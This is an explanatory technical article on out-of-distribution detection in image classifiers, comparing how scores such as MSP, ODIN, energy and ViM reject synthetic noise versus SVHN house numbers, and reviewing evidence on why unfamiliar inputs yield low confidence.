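# Why image classifiers reject synthetic noise more easily than natural images such as SVHN

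## How does an image classifier reject an image it was not trained for?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an image shows none of the classes a classifier has learned. Image classifiers need it because they choose from a fixed list of classes that has no option for "none of these". CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A CIFAR-10 classifier will assign one of these labels even to a photograph of a house number or a square of random coloured pixels.

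The probability a classifier gives its chosen label can differ a good deal between images, though. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) shows a CIFAR-10 classifier giving its top class a probability of 0.99 for a house-number photograph, against 1.0 for a real CIFAR-10 image. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average top probability of 0.77 on random pixels, using a different CIFAR-10 classifier. A rule that rejects every image with a top probability below 0.90 would accept that house number and reject a noise image with the average value. Many benchmarks show the same pattern over large numbers of images, though some show the reverse.

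### From image to score

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. The activations in the last hidden layer form a vector $h$, the features, and the length of that vector, $\lVert h\rVert$, is the feature norm. One more linear layer turns the features into a number for each class. These numbers are the logits, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, write as

$$l = W^\top h + b$$

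where $W$ holds one weight vector per class and $b$ a constant per class. Leaving the constant aside, a class gets a large logit when the features point in the direction of its weight vector, and a larger one still when the feature vector is long. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The simplest detector score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

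$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

With ten classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) cannot fall below 0.1, and it rises quickly as the largest logit increases because softmax exponentiates the logits. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is 3 higher, the MSP is 0.69. A lead of 5 gives 0.94 and a lead of 7 gives 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel say this exponential is why classifiers assign high probabilities to meaningless input. They still proposed the MSP as a detector score because images from the training classes tend to get even higher values.

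A detector gives each image a score, accepts images that score at or above a threshold, and rejects the others. Most later work keeps the trained classifier as it is and changes the score.

ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a temperature $T$ (up to 1,000 in their experiments) before the softmax, and shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

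$$S(x;T)=\max_k \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The detector's score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$. At a high temperature, it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest. The pixel shift helps because the gradient tends to be larger on images from the training classes, so their scores rise more. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes most of ODIN's success to the temperature, which in effect takes the score back from probabilities to logits. In the original experiments, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images from that set, so their results on noise come from a detector tuned on noise.

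The energy score of Liu and colleagues sums the evidence over all classes instead of taking one class's share of it. With the sign turned so that higher means more like the training data, and at temperature 1, it is

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{l_k}$$

The logarithm of the MSP equals the top logit minus the negative energy, so the MSP discards the overall size of the logits. The negative energy was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image, while their MSP values were almost identical. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on in-distribution images, since some classes get high logits whatever the input.

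Two further scores look at the features directly. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average $\mu_c$, measured relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction (their covariance $\Sigma$):

$$-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

One way to detect an image the classifier was not trained for is to model the features as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one per class, and measure how far the image's features are from the nearest one.

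ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the final layer compresses a long feature vector into a few logits, so features can change in some directions without moving any logit. The MSP and energy are blind to such changes. ViM first finds the subspace in which the training features mostly lie; as *In or Out?* (2023) explains it, OOD features should also have a part outside that subspace. ViM takes the length of the outside part, $\lVert r\rVert$, and multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ that brings it to the scale of the top logits on training images. It then treats the result as the logit of an extra "none of these" class. For ranking images, this is the same as subtracting the new logit from the energy score:

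$$\log \sum_k e^{l_k} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

### AUROC and the two versions of FPR95

Papers seldom commit to one threshold, since its best place depends on which mistakes cost more. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image (one from the same source and classes as the training images) scores higher than a random OOD image. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count a tie as half:

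$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, OOD images tend to score higher than in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that only the ranking of the scores matters. A detector can therefore still work well with an average MSP of 77% on noise, if almost every CIFAR-10 photograph scores above the noise.

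The other common figure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Suppose that a detector scores 20 images of each kind as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Score | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
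| 0.80 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 12 |

The 20 in-distribution images and 20 OOD images form 400 pairs. The in-distribution image scores higher in 370 of them, so the AUROC is 92.5%. Accepting 19 of the 20 in-distribution images requires a threshold of 0.80. Two of the 20 OOD images score above that threshold, so the FPR95 is 10%.

Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced a method that trains a classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on an auxiliary set of OOD images. Its evaluation treats OOD images as the positives, so the threshold has to catch 95% of them, and the FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector rejects. In the table above, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images requires a threshold between 0.90 and 0.97. That threshold also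 rejects four of the 20 in-distribution images, so the FPR95 is 20%, twice what the first definition gives for the same scores.

Real results differ just as much. With MSP as the score, CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the OOD set, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.8% and an FPR95 of 28.8%. For the same pairing and type of network, Liu and colleagues report nearly the same AUROC, 91.9%, but an FPR95 of 48.5%. Most of the gap in FPR95 very probably arises because Liu and colleagues follow the ODIN paper's convention of accepting 95% of in-distribution images. FPR95 figures from the ODIN paper and the Outlier Exposure paper cannot be compared. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also counts OOD images as the positives, so its stated definition matches that of the Outlier Exposure paper.

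AUROC and FPR95 can rank two scores differently even within one convention. When Liu and colleagues replaced the MSP score with the energy score on SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. The choice of metric can also affect whether noise or photographs look harder to reject.

### The photographs

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. None of CIFAR-100's hundred classes is also a CIFAR-10 class, but some are similar, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks in CIFAR-10.

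The house numbers come from SVHN, the Street View House Numbers dataset, which contains crops from Google Street View at the same 32 by 32 size, in ten classes, one per digit. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, count 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra, simpler images. They also found that the official training and test sets differ in distribution, and that the test images tend to be easier. This mismatch has little effect on digit classifiers, but it distorts the evaluation of models that estimate how probable an image is.

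Most of the other photographic test sets show scenes. SUN covers 397 kinds of scene, Places365 covers 365, and LSUN covers ten. iSUN contains 8,925 images from SUN. Textures contains close-ups of patterned surfaces, and Tiny ImageNet shows objects from 200 classes. Nearly all of these images are larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers must either shrink them or crop a small patch, and the choice changes the test. Liang and colleagues used both methods on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. They did not include SVHN, so their results compare noise with scenes and objects but not with house numbers.

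Unlike noise, photographic sets contain some images that do show a training class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Wang and colleagues point out that the "bubbly" category in Textures overlaps with the class "bubble" in ImageNet, the large photo collection used to train many bigger classifiers. Unless such images are removed from a benchmark, a detector that correctly accepts them will be marked wrong.

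### The noise

A CIFAR-sized image consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In a noise image, these numbers are random, and researchers generate them in several ways.

- **Uniform noise** gives every value between 0 and 1 the same chance. Liang and colleagues use it as a test set. Hendrycks and colleagues use it only for validation, that is, for choosing the settings of their method, and test on other kinds.
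- **Gaussian noise** takes each value from a bell curve. Liang and colleagues centre the curve on 0.5 with a variance of 1, then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues specify only an isotropic Gaussian, so the same name may stand for a different image.
- **Rademacher noise** sets each value to −1 or 1 with equal probability. For classifiers whose inputs run from 0 to 1, Hendrycks and colleagues use Bernoulli noise, which does the same with 0 and 1.
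- **Blobs** are computer-generated amorphous shapes with definite edges. They are synthetic, but neighbouring pixels inside a shape go together, which is not so in the other three.

The name "Gaussian" is misleading for the noise in the ODIN paper. The noise has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and its values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Each value has a 30.9% chance of being clipped to 0 and the same chance of being clipped to 1, so about 62% of all values end up at exactly 0 or 1. In 23.5% of pixels (0.617 cubed), all three colour values are at an extreme, which makes the pixel pure black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. The standard deviation after clipping is about 0.43, compared with 0.29 for uniform noise and 0.5 for Bernoulli noise, in which each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ODIN noise is therefore closer in contrast to Bernoulli noise than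 to uniform noise, and a classifier won't necessarily respond to all random noise in the same way.

### Near and far

Researchers often sort OOD sets into near and far groups by how closely their images resemble the training images in content and style. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because they also show single objects. They put MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365 in the far group. They expect these sets to be easier to detect because digits, textures and scenes differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics.

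Distance appears to matter among photographs. Liang and colleagues measured a statistical distance between CIFAR-100 and several photographic sets, and ODIN tended to do better on the more distant ones. To test a very near case, they trained a classifier on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD images. On one of their networks, ODIN accepted 81% of the OOD images at the 95% setting, only slightly fewer than the 84% that plain MSP accepted.

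That comparison did not include noise, and the OpenOOD benchmark has no noise sets among its tests. Authors who classify noise usually call it far OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues give both "different forms of noise" and CIFAR-10 against SVHN as examples of far OOD, so the label cannot explain why a detector would treat noise and SVHN differently. The label explains even less for ImageNet, because Zhang and colleagues found the thousand classes too varied to sort by meaning and grouped the OOD sets by how hard detectors had found them.

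## How much easier is noise to reject than natural images such as SVHN?

The size of the gap depends on the classifier, and sometimes the order reverses. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the MSP to score images with a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a common type of image network. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 97% for Gaussian noise and 95% for SUN scenes, so a noise image outscored a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 3% of pairs, and a scene did so in about 5%. On CIFAR-100, scenes were easier to reject than noise, with an AUROC of 91% against 88%.

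Noise was easier to reject on CIFAR-10 even though the classifier was more confident about it. The average top probability was 77% on noise and 72% on scenes. If every noise image scored close to 0.77, a threshold of 0.80 would reject them all. Scenes with scores between 0.4 and 1 could have a lower average and still pass that threshold fairly often. Hendrycks and Gimpel give only the averages, so this spread is a guess, but the two distributions of scores must differ in shape, because noise had the better AUROC despite its higher average.

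The kind of noise mattered too. The MNIST classifier had an AUROC of 99% on uniform noise but only 90% on Gaussian noise. Black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 photographs fell in between at 95%, and printed letters were the hardest to reject, at 85%.

### Scenes and objects against noise

Liang and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2017. On CIFAR-10, they trained two Wide ResNets (WRN-28-10 and WRN-40-4, where the numbers give depth and width) and a DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The FPR95 in the table is the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts. Each cell lists the figure for plain MSP first, then the one for their own ODIN score.

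| OOD set | WRN-28-10 | DenseNet | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9 / 23.4 | 34.7 / 4.3 | 49.8 / 36.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 45.6 / 25.5 | 40.8 / 7.5 | 62.3 / 49.1 |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0 / 21.8 | 39.3 / 8.7 | 34.6 / 23.0 |
| LSUN, resized | 35.0 / 17.6 | 33.6 / 3.8 | 54.5 / 35.1 |
| iSUN | 40.6 / 21.3 | 37.2 / 6.3 | 58.6 / 41.0 |
| Uniform noise | 1.6 / 0.0 | 23.5 / 0.0 | 26.6 / 3.2 |
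| Gaussian noise | 0.3 / 0.0 | 12.3 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 0.9 |

The gap is widest for WRN-28-10. With plain MSP, the model accepts about 350 of every 1,000 LSUN images and 3 of every 1,000 Gaussian noise images. The gap looks smaller in AUROC, which is 91.0% to 94.5% on the photographs, 99.2% on uniform noise and 99.5% on Gaussian noise.

The gap is much narrower on the other two networks. On WRN-40-4, uniform noise is only eight percentage points easier to reject than cropped LSUN images. DenseNet accepts almost fifteen times as much uniform noise as WRN-28-10, even though the two have similar error rates on CIFAR-10 (4.8% and 3.7%) and accept similar shares of the photographs. How well a network rejects noise is therefore hard to predict from its accuracy or its results on photographs.

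ODIN, with its settings tuned on each OOD set, removes nearly all the errors on noise, but its benefit on photographs varied by network. DenseNet's errors on photographs fell to between 3.8% and 8.7%, only slightly above its errors on noise, while WRN-28-10 still accepted about a fifth of the photographs. On CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 with plain MSP accepted a larger share of the noise than of any photographic set.

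Zhang and colleagues left the resized photographs out of the OpenOOD benchmark because obvious resizing artifacts make them trivial to detect. The artifacts don't seem to have helped plain MSP on the Wide ResNets, where it did no better on resized images than on cropped ones, but they may have contributed to ODIN's very low figures on DenseNet.

### SVHN and noise on the same classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both SVHN and noise in 2018, as part of the baseline for Outlier Exposure. The figures below are averages over ten runs for MSP on a 40-layer Wide ResNet, before Outlier Exposure training. FPR95 has its other meaning here, the percentage of in-distribution images that the detector rejects.

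| OOD set | CIFAR-10 classifier: FPR95 | CIFAR-10 classifier: AUROC | CIFAR-100 classifier: FPR95 | CIFAR-100 classifier: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 94.7 | 54.3 | 64.7 |
| Blobs | 16.2 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 75.3 |
| SVHN | 28.8 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
| LSUN | 38.7 | 89.1 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| Textures | 42.8 | 88.4 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| The other CIFAR set | 43.5 | 87.9 | 64.9 | 75.4 |
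| Places365 | 47.5 | 87.8 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 79.4 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier rejects SVHN less easily than Gaussian noise and blobs, but more easily than every other test set. Rejecting 95% of the SVHN house numbers means also rejecting 28.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs (the FPR95), twice the 14.4% for Gaussian noise. The difference in AUROC is only 2.9 points. SVHN is the easiest photographic set for this classifier to reject on both metrics, well ahead of CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set. The FPR95 gap between SVHN and CIFAR-100 is 14.7 points, about the same as the 14.4-point gap between Gaussian noise and SVHN.

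Rademacher noise is the hardest set to reject. Its FPR95 is nearly equal to that of Places365, but its AUROC is almost eight points lower. On average, a Rademacher image scores higher than 20.1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 12.2% for a Places365 image. FPR95 depends only on the upper end of the OOD scores, so the similar FPR95s mean that the most confident images in both sets score about equally high. But a typical Rademacher image scores higher than a typical Places365 image, which lowers the AUROC.

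The same difference between the metrics changes the answer for CIFAR-100. All three kinds of noise are easier to reject than SVHN and every other photographic set by FPR95, but Gaussian noise is the hardest set in the table by AUROC. On average, a Gaussian image scores higher than 35.3% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 28.6% for an SVHN image. However, a threshold that catches 95% of Gaussian images rejects 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 69.3% for a threshold that catches 95% of SVHN images. The noise scores seem to be clustered in the middle of the range, whereas some SVHN images score very high.

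A detector that must catch nearly every OOD image will do better on Gaussian noise than on SVHN here. But a detector with a much lower threshold, set so that it rarely rejects a CIFAR-100 image, could easily do worse on the noise.

### Classifiers trained on other images

The gap almost disappears when the classifier is trained on SVHN itself. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 16-layer Wide ResNet on 604,388 house numbers and tested it, again with plain MSP, on noise and photographs. At the threshold that catches 95% of the Gaussian noise, the detector wrongly rejects 5.4% of the house numbers. This error rate, called FPR95, is 6.0% for CIFAR-10, 5.6% for Places365, 6.4% for LSUN and 7.2% for Textures. Bernoulli noise (4.4%) and blobs (3.7%) are slightly easier to reject. Only a set of icons and emojis is much harder, at 11.4%.

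Swapping the roles of CIFAR-10 and SVHN changes how hard the unfamiliar images are to reject. A CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly rejects 28.8% of its own images in order to catch SVHN's house numbers, while an SVHN classifier wrongly rejects only 6.0% of its own images in order to catch CIFAR-10. How hard a photograph is to reject therefore depends partly on which photographs the classifier was trained on.

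Two classifiers with more varied training images reverse the order completely on AUROC. The first learned the 200 object classes of Tiny ImageNet:

- SVHN has an AUROC of 80.8%.
- Rademacher noise has 62.0%, blobs 48.2% and Gaussian noise 33.7%.

The other learned the 365 scene classes of Places365:

- SVHN has an AUROC of 96.6%.
- Gaussian noise has 72.2%, Rademacher noise 47.7% and blobs 41.9%.

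In four of these six noise results, the noise tends to score higher than the classifier's own test images. The Places365 classifier rejects house numbers almost as well as the SVHN classifier rejects scenes, but its AUROC is only 61.5% on scenes from 69 unfamiliar categories. Image size may explain part of the good result on SVHN. House numbers are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them for a classifier that expects bigger pictures would blur them, which could make them easier to reject.

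### Where SVHN stands in 2026

SVHN is still a standard test, and OpenOOD includes it in its far group. On CIFAR-10, the far group is easier to reject on average than the near group, as the benchmark's designers expected. With plain MSP on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.7% for the far group and 88.0% for the near group. On CIFAR-100, the far group is harder, with 77.8% against 80.3%.

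Results on SVHN have hardly changed for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with plain MSP. With ResNet-18, *TriScore* reports an AUROC of 91.6% and *GEODE* (2026) reports 92.6%, against 91.8% in the 2018 baseline. Newer scores add a little:

- The energy score reaches 92.4% in *TriScore* and 92.8% in *GEODE*.
- KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, reaches 93.1% in *GEODE*.
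- ViM reaches 94.0% in *TriScore*.

ViM's FPR95 on SVHN is 19.6%, compared with 24.2% for MSP. These figures probably follow OpenOOD's definition, because an FPR95 in the twenties with an AUROC near 92% matches the Outlier Exposure baseline much better than the ODIN convention. If so, a ViM detector that detects 95% of SVHN images also rejects about one in five CIFAR-10 images.

Some newer scores do much worse than MSP on SVHN. ASH, which sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero, has the best far-OOD average on ImageNet among the scores Zhang and colleagues applied to an already trained classifier. But on SVHN, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, *TriScore* reports an AUROC of 70.2% for ASH. GradNorm, a score computed from gradients, gets 49.9%, which is no better than guessing.

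Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a partial explanation for such failures. The theory behind methods that scale activations depends on the average activation, relative to its spread, being higher on in-distribution images than on OOD images. They measured this ratio in OpenOOD's four main settings and found the opposite in three of them. A score can therefore work well on one benchmark because of a property that another benchmark lacks.

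A better average doesn't always mean a better result on SVHN. With KNN as the score, *GEODE*'s method raises the AUROC on Textures from 88.5% to 93.8% but lowers it on SVHN from 93.1% to 92.7%. The highest averages for CIFAR-10 classifiers are a few points above these SVHN figures. *Perturb and Correct* (2026), which builds an ensemble from one trained network, reports an average AUROC of 95.1% over the four far sets. Zhang and colleagues report 96.7% for LogitNorm, which normalises the length of the logit vector during training. Neither average shows how much of the remaining error comes from SVHN.

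CIFAR-100 classifiers reject SVHN less reliably. *CORE* (2026) reports an AUROC on SVHN of 80.3% with MSP and 83.5% with energy, using ResNet-18. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) covers several networks, and its results for common scores mostly lie between 79% and 86%. With MSP in *CORE*, SVHN is slightly easier to reject than CIFAR-10 (78.7%) and much easier than MNIST (68.0%). A more specialised score, ComboOOD, reaches 95.7% on SVHN with a Wide ResNet in the same paper, but only 70.2% on the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-10.

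*DynProto* (2026) comes closest to rejecting all SVHN images with a CIFAR-100 classifier, reaching an FPR95 near zero on a DenseNet. The method keeps learning during the test by using the obvious OOD images it has identified as reference points for similar but less obvious ones. This works well when a test contains thousands of house numbers, because they resemble each other, but it would help much less with a single house number among other images.

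Pretraining on large image collections can also allow detectors to separate SVHN almost perfectly, though the result depends on the network. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests detectors that use features from a pretrained network and no class labels. The networks include three generations of DINO, a family of models that learn from images without labels. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, a small DINOv3 network reaches an AUROC of 99.4% on SVHN, and a larger one reaches 96.8%. The corresponding DINOv2 network reaches only 69.8% with the same detection score, and 82.9% with a version of the Mahalanobis distance.

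DINOv2 separates CIFAR-10 from similar objects better than from house numbers. Its AUROCs on CIFAR-100 are 89.4% and 95.2% with those two scores, so its results on SVHN are not simply due to a weak network. When SVHN is the in-distribution set instead, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 100.0% with both scores. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same asymmetry, in a much weaker form, with classifiers trained from scratch.

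*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) tested 38 pretrained networks on OpenOOD, using a score that measures whether an image's features change from layer to layer the way training images' features do. Adding this score to a strong Mahalanobis score lowered the FPR95 for all 38 networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so none of them had an FPR95 of zero on either benchmark beforehand. However, these results combine SVHN with other OOD sets.

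Some detectors that rely on text pretraining compare an image with a prepared list of words for things outside the classifier's classes. *DynProto* reports that these detectors do poorly on SVHN because pictures of digits match few of the words on the list.

SVHN is therefore close to solved for some pretrained networks and for detectors that adapt during the test, but not for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and even less so for an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier. OpenOOD has no noise sets, so we can't tell from these newer results whether the gap between SVHN and noise has widened or narrowed.

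The best direct evidence on the gap between noise and SVHN is still the 2018 baseline, which compares SVHN with three kinds of noise on four classifiers. Noise was easier to reject than SVHN in six of the twelve comparisons by FPR95 and in four by AUROC, all four involving CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The gap is common for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on Gaussian or uniform noise, but it is not a general property of image classifiers.

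## Why does noise often leave a classifier unsure?

One explanation is that a trained network responds weakly to patterns its training images did not contain. Random pixels would then produce a short feature vector, which would give small logits and therefore probabilities close to an even split. The MSP would be low, so the detector would reject the image.

The step from small logits to a low MSP is simple arithmetic. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one class a logit of 8 and the other nine a logit of 0. Multiplying all ten logits by the same factor changes the MSP as follows:

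| Factor | Largest logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.858 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

Halving the logits lowers the MSP by only 14 points, but halving them again lowers it by another 41. A network's features could therefore shrink to half their length and still produce a fairly high MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average MSP of 0.77 on noise, which corresponds to multiplying the logits in this example by about 0.43. Their classifier was less confident on noise than on a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, but its probabilities were still far from evenly split between the classes.

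Features and logits shrink together if the constants in the last layer are small. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that they tend to be small in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Without the constants, the logit of class $k$ is

$$l_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of that class. The feature norm multiplies every logit, so a shorter feature vector has the same effect as a higher softmax temperature. Pearce and colleagues prove that shortening the features always lowers the top probability if their direction stays the same. Direction matters as well, though. Features that favour two classes equally give an MSP of at most 0.5, however long they are.

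### How the features become shorter

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer an account of why unfamiliar inputs end up with short features. A typical layer multiplies its input activations $\phi_i$ by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a vector of constants $b_i$ (the biases), and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

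$$\phi_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\phi_i + b_i)$$

Training fits the weights to patterns that help distinguish the training classes. Activations from training images occupy only a few of the many possible directions, and the weights respond mainly to those. Activations from an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, and multiplying by $W_i$ removes most of the component in those other directions.

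In a simplified example, a layer has two inputs, and its weights respond only to the first. For a familiar image with activations (4, 0), the layer outputs 4. For an unfamiliar image with activations (2, 3.46), it outputs only 2, even though the two activation vectors have the same length. Later layers can weaken the signal further. If each of ten layers passed on 10% less of the signal for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one, the unfamiliar image's final feature vector would be about 35% as long as the familiar image's.

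The biases are the same for every image. As $W_i\phi_i$ shrinks, they make up more of each layer's output, and the network gives nearly the same answer whatever the input. Kang and colleagues find that this answer is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

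Here $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, the OCS assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency among the training labels. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so its OCS is 0.1 for every class, which gives the lowest possible MSP.

If 90% of the training images were cats, the OCS would give "cat" a probability of 0.9, and a classifier that reverted to the OCS on noise would be confident. The account therefore predicts low confidence only when the training classes are reasonably balanced.

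### The experiments on distribution shift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews. They used three losses: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting the reward of each possible decision, and Gaussian negative log-likelihood for predicting a number together with its uncertainty. They trained a transformer, DistilBERT, on the reviews, but all the image networks were convolutional, so the main results don't cover image transformers.

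To measure how far a test set had shifted from the training data, they trained a simple discriminator to tell the two apart. For images, this was a linear classifier on the features of a separate, pretrained ResNet-18. The shift score was the average probability the discriminator gave that a test image came from the test set, and it runs from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1 for perfectly separable ones. Across the datasets and losses, the main network's predictions moved closer to the OCS as the shift score rose.

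Kang and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the score. A test set containing only one kind of training image would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network would handle it well.

Smaller outputs alone can't explain all of the results. The networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty predicted a larger variance as the shift grew, as their OCS requires. The reward-prediction networks were trained with a reward of 1 for a correct CIFAR-10 label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so their OCS is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As Kang and colleagues added noise to photographs of automobiles, these networks abstained more often.

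They looked for the mechanism inside a small MNIST network, using rotated digits, and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs with added noise. They computed two ratios:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\lVert W_i\phi_i(x)\rVert^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lVert V^\top\phi_j(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_j(x)\rVert^2}$$

The ratio on the left compares the strength of the signal for shifted images with its strength for ordinary ones. In the later layers, this ratio fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further the more layers the signal had passed through. The ratio on the right is the share of an image's activations that lies in the directions $V$ to which the layer's weights respond most strongly, and it also fell as the shift increased. When Kang and colleagues replaced the signal at a late layer with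 zeros, so that only the biases contributed, the output was close to the OCS.

Similar trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and other renditions of the same classes. They also appeared with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, so the shrinking isn't an artefact of one way of rescaling activations.

These are good tests of the mechanism, but they don't directly compare noise with SVHN. In the classification experiments, the shifted images still show the training classes, such as an automobile with noise added. Adding more noise to a photograph brings it closer to pure noise, so the CIFAR-10 result is relevant to random pixels, but it is much less relevant to a sharp photograph of a house number.

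### What the theorem assumes

Kang and colleagues also prove that training pushes each weight matrix in a simplified deep and wide network towards responding to a single direction. The network has ReLU layers, no biases and two classes, and it is trained with an exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof assumes that the inputs have length at most 1, that the network fits its training data perfectly, and that a smaller network can separate the classes by a fixed margin.

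The theorem considers inputs whose activations mostly miss that direction at some layer. If the part along it has an average length of at most $\varepsilon$, the average size of the output is at most roughly

$$C_0\left(\varepsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants. The theorem does not prove that noise, or any other kind of unfamiliar image, misses the direction. Kang and colleagues put that forward as a hypothesis, supported by their measurements.

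The bound is also weak for deep networks. Its second term approaches 1 as depth increases, so the bound does not guarantee a small output even when $\varepsilon = 0$. An earlier step in the proof contains a tighter term that shrinks with depth, which fits the intended conclusion better.

A separate result covers a network with one bias added to its last layer. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or 1) of the training points closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the OCS only if those points have about the same class balance as the whole training set.

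### Exceptions

Adversarial inputs are an exception to this pattern. Kang and colleagues changed MNIST digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. These images scored higher than the originals on the discriminator's measure of shift, but their activations were larger in every layer and the predictions were further from the OCS. They suggest that the changes align the activations more closely with the weights, whereas the mechanism depends on weaker alignment.

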